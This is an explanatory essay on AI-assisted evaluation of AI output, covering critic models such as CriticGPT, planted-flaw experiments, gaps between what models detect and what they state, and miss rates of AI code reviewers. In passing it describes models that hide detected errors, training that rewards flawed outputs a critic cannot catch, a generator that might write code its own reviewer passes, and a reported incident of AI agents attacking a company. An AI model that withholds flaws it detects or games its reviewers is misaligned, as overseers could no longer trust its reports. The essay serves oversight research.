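# What people must still be able to do themselves when AI helps them evaluate AI

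## Assisted evaluation and the four skills in question

In assisted evaluation, a person judges the output of one AI system with the help of another. The person decides whether a summary, a piece of code or a record of what an AI agent did is correct, safe or what somebody asked for, and the assisting AI supplies criticism, evidence or arguments. The person is the evaluator, though researchers who stage debates between AIs say "judge" and those who run labelling work say "rater". Evaluation without an AI's help is unaided.

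Developers need human judgments of AI outputs to train their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs for the same request, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the original model until its outputs score well on that prediction. If an evaluator consistently mistakes a bad kind of output for a good one, the system learns to produce it. Developers also use human judgments to measure how often a model errs before they release it, and safety reviewers read records of what a system did to find out whether it misbehaved.

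RLHF became attractive because recognising a good output is usually quicker than producing one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) make this point in an OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, but predict that as models improve, even seasoned experts will fail to assess their outputs reliably. The volume of output is a separate difficulty. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Safety reviewers have met the same problem. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who analysed the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that he had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and that nobody could have understood them without relying heavily on AI tools.

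Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise AI on tasks too hard or too long for them to judge alone. Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean covering a great many items. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an early account of how AI can help. People first train a model on an easier auxiliary task, which they can still evaluate, and then use that model to help them with the harder one. This depends on the auxiliary task being easier to judge. In the paper's example, verifying a bug in code is easier than finding it.

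The auxiliary task in that example is critique. A critic is a model that points out flaws in an output, and a critique is the text it writes. Critiques go wrong in two ways. A false claim is a reported flaw that isn't there (papers also say "hallucinated bug"), and an omission is a real flaw that the critic doesn't report. McAleese and colleagues explain why a single quality score would blur the two. For example, a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also contains a false claim is probably more useful than one that raises two quibbles and contains no errors. They therefore asked their human raters about omissions, false claims and trivial complaints separately.

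An evaluator assisted by an AI critic still has work to do, which may require four skills: checking whether the critic's claims are true, noticing what it left out, understanding what the task required, and distrusting the critic by the right amount.

### One function, judged with a critic's help

A few lines of code are enough to exercise all four skills. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes a task asking for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, with the restriction that "Files outside of the directory "/safedir" should not be allowed to be accessed." ChatGPT's solution converts the path to absolute form with abspath(), then uses startswith() to check that the result begins with "/safedir" and raises an error if it does not. OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, highlighted the startswith() line. According to its critique, the check is insecure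 because users could get round it with symbolic links or similarly named directories, and the programmer should use commonpath() or a more robust method.

One test is enough to check the complaint about similarly named directories. The path "/safedir2/notes.txt" begins with the eight characters of "/safedir", so the function opens the file even though "/safedir2" is a different directory. An evaluator who runs this test no longer depends on the critic for that claim. The flaw also occurs in published software. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, publishes a record of the same combination of abspath() and startswith() in a Python package, in every release from May 2023 onward. CodeQL, a tool that scans code for security holes, covers the Java version in its rule *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote* and gives it a severity of 9.3.

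Checking the claim about symbolic links takes more knowledge. A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another location, so "/safedir/link" may lead to "/etc/passwd", a system file that lists user accounts. The Python documentation's *os.path* page describes abspath() as doing little more than tidying the path's text, and an older edition warns that such tidying can change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links. The text "/safedir/link" therefore passes the test, and the critique is right again. However, its suggested fix solves only part of the problem. The commonpath() function compares whole directory names, which keeps out "/safedir2", but the critique applies it to the result of abspath(), so the link still gets through. To stop the link, the programmer has to call realpath(), which follows links to the file's actual location.

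| Path given to the function | Where the file is | ChatGPT's startswith() test | commonpath(), as the critique suggests | commonpath() after realpath() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | inside | opens | opens | opens |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | outside | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir2/notes.txt | outside | opens | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir/link (leads to /etc/passwd) | outside | opens | opens | refuses |

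An evaluator who tried "/safedir2/notes.txt", saw that the critic was right about the bug, and accepted its recommended fix would approve a function that still leaks. Checking a critique means checking each of its claims, including the fix.

The assumption that verifying is easier than finding becomes less reliable in harder cases. McAleese and colleagues warned that their contractors might struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims. Maja Trębacz, who co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, gave a talk with the same title as the post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In it, she recalled several occasions when she thought a comment by OpenAI's reviewer on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's digging that it was right.

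Noticing an omission is a different activity, because nothing in the critique points to it. ChatGPT's function refuses a forbidden request by raising an error named FileAccessError. Python has no built-in error of that name, and the lines that OpenAI printed don't define it. Unless the unprinted code defines it, a forbidden request will crash the function with an error about an unknown name. The file stays closed, so the damage is small, but a larger program written to catch the refusal and carry on would stop. CriticGPT's critique does not mention this. To notice it, the evaluator has to read the function as though no critique existed, including the lines that the critic didn't highlight.

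The evaluator must also know what the requester wanted. The task specification is the statement, written or implied, of what an output must do or satisfy, and here most of it is implied. The wording leaves open whether a symbolic link inside "/safedir" counts as access to an outside file. An administrator who placed the link there on purpose would say it does not. The wording also leaves open whether "notes.txt" on its own means the file of that name in "/safedir". ChatGPT's function looks for it in whatever directory the program is running from. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) wrote the task for an experiment with 47 programmers, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They graded an answer as secure only if it blocked both symbolic links and the ".." notation for climbing out of a directory, though the wording given to participants mentions neither.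 By that standard ChatGPT's function is at best partially secure, and an evaluator could not learn this from the code, the critique or the task's text.

The same experiment shows how trust can be misplaced. Of the 33 participants who had an AI assistant, 12% gave a secure answer to this task, compared with 29% of the 14 who worked without one. These groups are small, and the difference is not reliable once Perry and colleagues control for experience. The trust ratings are more suggestive. Participants with secure answers to this task afterwards rated their trust in the assistant to write secure code at 1.5 on average, while those with insecure answers rated it at 4.0. One participant asked the assistant to refuse files outside "/safedir", received a function that checked whether the path began with that text, and submitted it. ChatGPT's 2024 solution has the same flaw.

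### What a critic's silence is worth

General suspicion would not have helped that participant much more, since an evaluator who doubts everything rejects good advice along with bad. Calibrated distrust, which means doubting an assistant in proportion to how often it errs on the kind of item at hand, is more useful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes the underlying idea from the human-factors researchers Lee and See, who in 2004 defined appropriate reliance as trust that matches what a system can do.

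Bayes' theorem turns this into numbers. The ones that follow are illustrative, and no experiment produced them. Suppose that 30% of outputs contain a flaw, and that the critic flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones. Then

P(flaw | flag) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

P(flaw | silence) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 9%

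Most flags are correct, though nearly one in four is a false alarm. The absence of a flag is a good sign, and an evaluator short of time could reasonably accept unflagged items without checking them.

Now suppose that the outputs are flawed as often as before, but most of the flaws are ones the critic misses, so it flags only 20% of the flawed outputs. The chance that an unflagged output is flawed becomes 0.24 / 0.87, or about 28%, which is almost the rate among all outputs. The lack of a flag is then almost no evidence that an output is sound. Flags also become less reliable, since only 46% of flagged outputs are now flawed.

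An evaluator who watches only the critic will probably misread the change, because flags fall from 31 in every hundred outputs to 13, which looks like improvement. To detect the change, someone has to judge a sample of the unflagged outputs unaided. In a sample of fifty, a reviewer who missed nothing would expect to find about four flawed outputs before the change and about fourteen after it. Calibrated distrust thus depends on the skill of noticing omissions, because the evaluator cannot estimate an assistant's error rate on unflagged items from the assistant's output.

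Training can bring about such a change. Saunders and colleagues observed that when evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. If evaluators rely on a critic, training rewards answers in which the critic finds no flaws. Estimates of the critic's hit rate may also be too high from the start. Researchers often measure this rate with planted flaws, which are errors inserted on purpose, and McAleese and colleagues concede that their planted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models make naturally.

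Some silence is deliberate. Trębacz and colleagues tuned OpenAI's deployed reviewer to comment only when a comment was worth its cost, and wrote the criterion as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where each C is a cost: the damage a true finding prevents, the effort of checking it, and the harm of a false alarm. They accepted somewhat fewer real finds in exchange for comments that developers would bother to read. The trade is sensible, and it changes what silence means. If the illustrative critic became choosier, and flagged 60% of flawed outputs and 2% of sound ones, a flag would mean a flaw 93% of the time, but the chance of a flaw behind a silence would rise from 9% to 15%. Trębacz and colleagues name the corresponding danger themselves: teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

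### While the assistant works, and when it does not

Experiments often report only whether people with the assistant judged better than people without it. This result doesn't separate the skills that add something while the assistant works from the skills the evaluator needs when it fails or misleads.

Another illustrative calculation shows how much the value of an evaluator's own skill can depend on the assistant's accuracy. One evaluator, the follower, always accepts the assistant's answer. Another, the sceptic, catches half of the assistant's errors but wrongly overrules it on 5% of the items it got right. When the assistant is right on 90% of items, the follower scores 90% and the sceptic 90.5%, a difference that hardly any experiment would detect. If the assistant's accuracy drops to 60%, the follower scores 60% and the sceptic 77%. The sceptic's advantage grows from half a point to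 17 points, provided the sceptic has not lost the skill through disuse.

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong and judging worse than one would have alone. The comparison with unaided judgment is essential because a person who would have erred anyway is no worse off for following bad advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines judgments that courts issue against a party that has not responded to a claim. It counted the instances in which assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation while unassisted reviewers got the same legal requirement right. There were few such instances per requirement, and gains elsewhere outweighed them. This is good news for a court that wants fewer errors overall, but the net gain does not show whether the losses fell on the cases that mattered most.

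*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing participants an AI's two candidate answers helped most on items the AI had already answered correctly, where human input was least needed. The study used 122 items on which the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points over the baseline on the 46 items the AI had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

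An assistant that fails by accident leaves gaps that an evaluator can learn to expect, whereas a misleading one may err exactly where nobody looks. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model, which might help the generator write code that the reviewer will pass. Her team compares how often the reviewer finds real issues in human-written and machine-written code. By December 2025 they had seen no meaningful weakening, although they acknowledge that the comparison is only a proxy. Greenblatt had less evidence to rely on in the Hugging Face investigation, where the agents analysing the transcripts were about as capable as those that had carried out the attack.

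## Finding planted flaws in summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues' experiment at OpenAI was probably the first large test of whether AI-written critiques help human evaluators. To count the flaws a critic missed, they needed to know which flaws were there, and this isn't known in advance for ordinary outputs. So they asked people to write summaries that contained a flaw of their own choosing.

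The task was topic-based summarisation, which means answering a question about a text in a paragraph or less. One question was about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, as described in an article. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. For each question, the researchers collected three summaries. Their best model wrote one, and a contractor wrote one in good faith and then another meant to mislead. The misleading summary had to contain a flaw that was severe but slow to spot, and the contractor wrote down what it was.

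Six other contractors evaluated the summaries for each question. Two evaluated each summary, one unaided and one assisted. They had to list as many different critiques as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed to, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit. Assisted evaluators also saw up to eight critiques from the same model that had written the machine summary. The researchers sampled these at different levels of randomness, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. Evaluators could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

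### What the critiques added

The people who wrote the misleading summaries later checked whether any evaluator had caught the intended flaw and whether each critique was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

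The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Critiques helped evaluators find roughly a quarter of the flaws that unaided evaluators missed. Assisted evaluators still missed more than half of the intended flaws, although they had no deadline, knew their job was to find faults, and were working on a task that takes about ten minutes.

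Saunders and colleagues compared validity because they worried that evaluators given a long list of suggestions might accept bad ones. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that the evaluators were filtering out bad suggestions. The paper prints 70 of the model's critiques of ten randomly chosen summaries, and people judged only 39 of them helpful. Their judgments were sometimes inconsistent. For one story, they accepted "The answer could mention the Transitioners" and rejected "The answer should mention the Transitioners". Because the total number of critiques rose, the steady share also meant more bad critiques, as the last row of the table shows.

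Evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques that they used. They may have left the rest unchanged because the wording was good, or because they hadn't examined those critiques closely. The validity result favours the first explanation, at least for this task.

The effect on the evaluators' own searching is less clear. Across all three kinds of summary, assisted evaluators listed about 50% more critiques than unaided ones, but they took about as many from the model as unaided evaluators wrote in total, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. The model may have raised points they would have made anyway, or they may have looked less hard once they had a list. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters when the model omits a flaw, because evaluators who look less hard would be more likely to miss it too.

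One of the paper's printed examples shows the help working, and another shows it failing. In the first, a misleading summary about the film-maker Andrew Birkin claimed that people called him reckless "before he moved into a silver bus". The unaided evaluator complained only that the summary misconstrued some details, while the assisted evaluator adopted the model's critique that the text mentions no such move. In the second, the honest summary ended by noting that the Isle of Man Treasury's customs division handles almost 50 responsibilities. The misleading version dropped that sentence, which made a handful of duties look like the full list. The unaided evaluator objected to a detail about staff numbers. The assisted evaluator adopted a critique about the difference between the Treasury and the division, which the model had scored at 0.04 for helpfulness. Neither noticed the missing sentence.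 The paper prints only the critiques that evaluators used, so the example doesn't show whether the model had also pointed out the omission.

Evaluators found more flaws when they saw more model critiques. In an earlier trial, they listed 0.74 critiques per summary unaided, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, and the eight-critique group took no longer than the unaided group. The count was still rising at eight, which suggests that the model could have produced more useful critiques than each evaluator saw.

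### Detecting a flaw and stating it

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the company's announcement of the work, describes a long-run hope for assistants that do all the cognitive labour of evaluation, so that people can focus on communicating their preferences. Such an assistant would have to state every flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues devised a test of whether their assistant did this, which they called the generator-discriminator-critique gap.

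The name refers to three abilities. Generation is writing an answer. Discrimination is judging whether an answer is flawed, which the model does by giving a probability, without having to identify the flaw. Critique is describing a flaw in words that a person can check. The researchers trained a single model on all three tasks, so that anything it learned for one should be available for the others.

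To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question and then selected one of them by different methods:

1. For generation, they took an answer at random.
2. For discrimination, they took the answer to which the model gave the lower probability of a flaw.
3. For critique, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated whether it was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers took the answer that came off better.

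People then judged the quality of the selected answers. If the critiques include everything the discriminator detects, selecting by critique should do about as well as selecting by discrimination. If discrimination does better, the difference measures how much the model detects but leaves out of its critiques.

Suppose one of two summaries has a serious error, and the model puts the probability of a flaw at 80% for that summary and 20% for the other. Choosing by these probabilities (discrimination) gives the sound summary. If the model's critiques of both summaries are only quibbles about phrasing, the person rating them can't tell which summary is sound and does no better than chance. One way to score a selection method is by how often its chosen answer beats one drawn at random from the same pair. Random selection scores 50%. Perfect selection scores 75%, because half the time the random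 answer is the chosen one, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the chosen answer wins outright. The differences between the abilities therefore have to fit within 25 points.

The model did better at discrimination than at critique on summarisation and on a logic puzzle that requires finding true or false values that satisfy a formula. It did better at critique on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions. The researchers suspect that critique's advantage on those tasks comes from their method. A critic can benefit from guessing if someone else checks the guess, and here a person, or a program on the artificial tasks, checked every critique. This bias makes it harder to detect flaws that the model recognises but doesn't state, so the summarisation result is more striking.

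Saunders and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Discrimination improved too, and the gap between critique and discrimination stayed about the same on summarisation. The gap may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, and it grew on the reading questions. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one helped, but apparently not enough to match discrimination.

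The researchers point out that a discriminator could recognise the style of a contractor who tends to write poor summaries and mark the answer down without having found any flaw it could state. Part of the gap may therefore not reflect hidden knowledge. They also used human judgments of summaries as their standard, though their own experiment had shown that such judgments miss many flaws.

Both readings have the same consequence for the evaluator. When the critiques of an answer are trivial, the answer may be sound, the model may have failed to detect a flaw, or it may have detected one without stating it. Asking the model to also estimate the probability of a flaw would help with unstated flaws, since a high probability next to trivial critiques is a reason to keep looking. But the estimate would not show where to look, and it would not help with flaws the model fails to detect. Finding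 those flaws is the evaluator's job unless someone has shown that the critic finds them in the kind of item being evaluated.

### Whether newer critics state what they detect

AI critics have improved a great deal since 2022, but they still miss serious flaws. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI systems that review scientific papers with human reviewers. The most thorough system, Reviewer2, caught 64% of critical flaws and 47% of minor ones, while people caught 31% and 25%. A human reviewer could learn a lot from such a critic but would still have to find about a third of the critical flaws without it. Planted errors have been harder for AI to find. *FLAWS* (2025) tested models on 713 errors that AI models had inserted into scientific papers. The leading models of late 2025 identified at most 39% of them, even when each could offer ten candidates. Some of the inserted errors may not be real errors,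 and newer models would probably do better.

Benchmarks like these count the flaws a critic reports, so they cannot show whether the critic missed an unreported flaw or noticed it and didn't mention it. Some scoring methods don't even show whether the critic found a real flaw. *RealCritic* (2025) criticized an earlier benchmark for treating a critique as good whenever its verdict on the solution was correct, which gives full credit to a model that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason.

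*RPCBench* (2026) offers some evidence that detection is now the bigger obstacle. It tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. On average the models detected the premise 52% of the time, but once they detected it, most could usually locate the problem and respond sensibly. If critics in general work this way, they never noticed most of the flaws they leave out, and pressing them to be more forthcoming would recover few of those flaws. However, the score depends on what a model writes, so a model that noticed the false premise and went along with it would score the same as one that missed it.

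Researchers use linear probes to look for information that a model's written reply may not show. These are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic. Given one corrupted and one clean chain, their probes identified the corrupted one more than 98% of the time. The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors, because it clustered at two extreme values with indistinguishable error rates. However, the probes could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong, so detecting an internal trace of an error is not yet enough to judge the output.

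A probe may also respond to something shallower than the error, much as a discriminator might respond to a contractor's style. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested this on a very small model that had to check candidate sentences against given premises. The model answered yes to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly, while probes on its activations told right candidates from wrong ones. Much of that signal survived when the researchers deleted the premises, so the probe was partly registering how plausible a sentence sounded. But when the wrong candidate used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, where 0.5 is chance. The activations therefore also reflected some real checking against the premises that the model's answers did not show.

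Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of small open models as they solved school maths problems. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 43% of cases. An evaluator reading the DeepSeek reasoning would see an error that the model had in some sense corrected without saying so. The smallest DeepSeek model recovered much less often from its own mistakes on the same kind of problem, in only about one case in nine.

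These probe studies all used models far smaller than the critics an evaluator would have in 2026, and they tested arithmetic and short logical checks, which are very different from reviewing a summary or a codebase. They make it plausible that larger models also detect errors they don't report, but they don't show how common this is in the best current systems.

Training can help a model miss fewer errors. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained only on examples accepted 98.8% of correct answers and flagged 11.4% of wrong ones. When the researchers added a reward for accurate critiques to its later training, the share of wrong reasoning steps that it flagged rose from 31.6% to 57.3%, so it still missed more than two in five. However, *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found that some of the strongest critics of reasoning about audio judged their own reasoning less accurately than that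 of other models. This matters wherever one model both writes and criticises the output, as in OpenAI's experiment.

Adding layers of AI critiques has helped little so far. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave people hard math exam questions. People answered 44% correctly on their own, 69% with two AI answers to compare, 70% with AI critiques of those answers, and 66% with a further layer of critiques.

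In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document in which it publishes its test results, Anthropic reports that the model is much less likely than any predecessor to leave flawed code unreported. This is the developer's own measurement. The lower rate could mean that the model detects more flaws or that it holds back fewer of those it detects.

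## Code review with CriticGPT

Two years after the summarisation experiment, OpenAI researchers used planted flaws again, this time in code. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise Python code that ChatGPT had written. They compared it with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4%.

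### Planted bugs as an answer key

Contractors planted bugs by editing ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle error, then described the error as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers also asked them to run a critic on the altered code and confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for the critics and the research team to find.

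Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code side by side, without being told who or what had written each one. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it reported the planted bug, and on omissions, nitpicks and false claims. For the final evaluation, the researchers made sure nobody rated their own critique, because contractors had tended to overrate their own work while the training data was being collected.

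McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because of two limits of their evaluators. Contractors struggled with obscure claims, and they might fail to spot an important problem that a critique left out. A rater who has a description of the bug only has to check whether the critique mentions it. Raters agreed with each other much more often when they had such a description. On ordinary low-rated answers without one, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that these inconsistent ratings were the cause.

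The researchers tested the critics on planted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT mistakes that a contractor had already noticed during routine labelling. The natural bugs were less severe and easier to find, as one would expect of bugs that a person had already caught. Neither set contains the natural errors that people usually miss, which matter most for safety review.

### Who caught more bugs

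CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On natural errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.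 CriticGPT did find errors that a person had missed, but about three in four of its reports did not lead to a substantial downgrade.

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques to find out why the contractors did worse, and offer three explanations in order of importance. Unaided contractors made fewer comments, even with 50 minutes per item. They sometimes lacked knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. And some of the planted bugs were hard to find.

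Contractors who stop after two good comments might find more problems if someone paid or instructed them to keep looking, but the researchers did not test this. Missing knowledge is harder to fix with an assistant, because a contractor who doesn't know a library also can't easily tell whether a critic's claim about it is true. The researchers are confident that some people could outperform the models, so their result describes experienced paid reviewers, whose judgments train the systems, rather than the limit of human skill.

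In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. AI critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems, and an early version of the critic couldn't find the bugs in them with a single critique.

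### The price of finding more

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. Suppose, for example, that each claim has a 20% chance of identifying the bug and a 25% chance of being false, independently of the other claims. A critique with two claims would then find the bug 36% of the time and contain at least one false claim 44% of the time. With five claims, the figures would be 67% and 76%.

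McAleese and colleagues built a way to choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. Their procedure forces the critic to quote a section of the code and comment on it, generates several continuations, keeps the most promising, and repeats. This produces 28 candidate critiques, from which the procedure selects the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted sections

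The reward model predicts how highly a contractor would rate the critique. Raising the length modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

Without the search procedure, CriticGPT made more precise claims than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. Training on planted bugs had taught it to omit many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

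A false claim can be hard to recognise. In one printed example, a programmer had written functions to encrypt and decrypt a message with the Python package pycryptodome. One of CriticGPT's comments was that the code throws away the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the message. This comment is correct, and the flaw is serious. Another was that the code should import the package under its "preferred" name, Cryptodome, to avoid a clash with an outdated package called pycrypto. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is false, without specifying which. The advice about the name is probably false, since pycryptodome installs under the name Crypto, and Cryptodome is the name used by a sister package, pycryptodomex. However, pycryptodome does clash with pycrypto if both are installed. An evaluator would have to look up the packages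 to tell which part of the comment is true.

### What contractors did with a critic's draft

In the assisted condition, the researchers filled in the contractor's response with CriticGPT's comments before the contractor started. The contractor could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Other contractors then rated the result on the natural bugs.

| | Contractor alone | CriticGPT alone | Contractor with CriticGPT |
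|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | lowest | higher | about the same as CriticGPT alone |
| Nitpicks and false claims | fewest | most | in between |
| How often raters preferred it to the unaided contractor's critique | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

The teams had a better combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy than a model did at any setting. But when raters compared critiques with those of unaided contractors, they preferred the teams' critiques no more often than CriticGPT's.

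Contractors often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. This suggests that they mainly relied on their ability to reject false claims and did little to find omissions. The ratings fit this reading, since the teams made fewer false claims than the critic but were no more comprehensive.

There are other possible reasons for the lack of additions. Contractors working alone found fewer bugs than CriticGPT did, so it may have left few that they could have found. A response that already contains four comments may also look finished. And contractors may have added comments about real bugs but deleted other correct comments, leaving the total unchanged. The researchers didn't compare pre-filled responses with ones in which contractors wrote their own critique before seeing CriticGPT's, which would help separate these explanations.

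The fall in false claims also has a weakness, because the raters who counted the claims came from the same pool as the contractors who deleted them. If a false claim about an obscure library fooled the contractor, it could easily have fooled the rater, who would then have recorded it as valid. The measured improvement therefore covers only false claims that people with this background can recognise.

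### How much AI reviewers still miss

A team that mostly deletes comments can only be as thorough as its critic, so it matters what the critic misses. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which uses AI reviewers to check code before accepting it. Every change had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but by stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. The researchers varied the "effort" setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

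| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 |

CriticGPT raised many false alarms in order to catch more bugs, whereas these reviewers raised few false alarms but missed many bugs. This is partly because they were instructed to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. A human evaluator working with them needs to be able to find the bugs they missed, more than to delete bad comments.

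About one in six of the Django changes that pass the standard tests fails the stricter ones. Shen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, 91.2% of the changes Opus accepts at high effort are correct, compared with 83.3% before any review. The same figures imply that about a third of Opus's rejections would be mistaken, because correct changes are so much more common than wrong ones that even a low false-alarm rate affects many of them.

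Running the same reviewer again would probably not help much. When the researchers repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, it reached the same verdict every time, although with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Opus also accepted wrong changes more often when it appeared to rely on its memory of Django's official fix (34 of 48, compared with 54 of 117 in the other reviews). Harder changes may explain this association, and the researchers used another copy of Opus to decide which reviews relied on memory. If the association holds up, a reviewer that seems to know a project well may deserve more distrust.

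For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not require what the stricter test checks, so some of these misses may not be real misses. Without those 32, the advantage of high effort over low effort is no longer statistically reliable for any model.

### How people check an AI's comments

Developers act on only a minority of AI review comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60–70% of language models' comments remained unresolved. These numbers are not false-alarm rates, because developers also ignore comments that are true but trivial, and busy developers may ignore important ones.

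For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of the 1,202 who answered a question about AI-written comments on code they review, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. The listed answers did not include looking for problems that the comments had missed, so the survey doesn't show how common that is. In answer to a separate question, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

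Seventy-one per cent of these developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem. Some interviewees described this shift as a benefit of leaving small defects to AI. But one described an AI-written fix that solved its problem while introducing a fault in how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the change. To catch the fault earlier, a reviewer would have had to know how the rest of the product depended on the code, not only what the fix was for.

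Missing context can also make people report flaws that aren't there. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT showed only part of the "/safedir" function, so a careful reader could suspect that the function raises an undefined error. The full listing in the paper's appendix defines that error.

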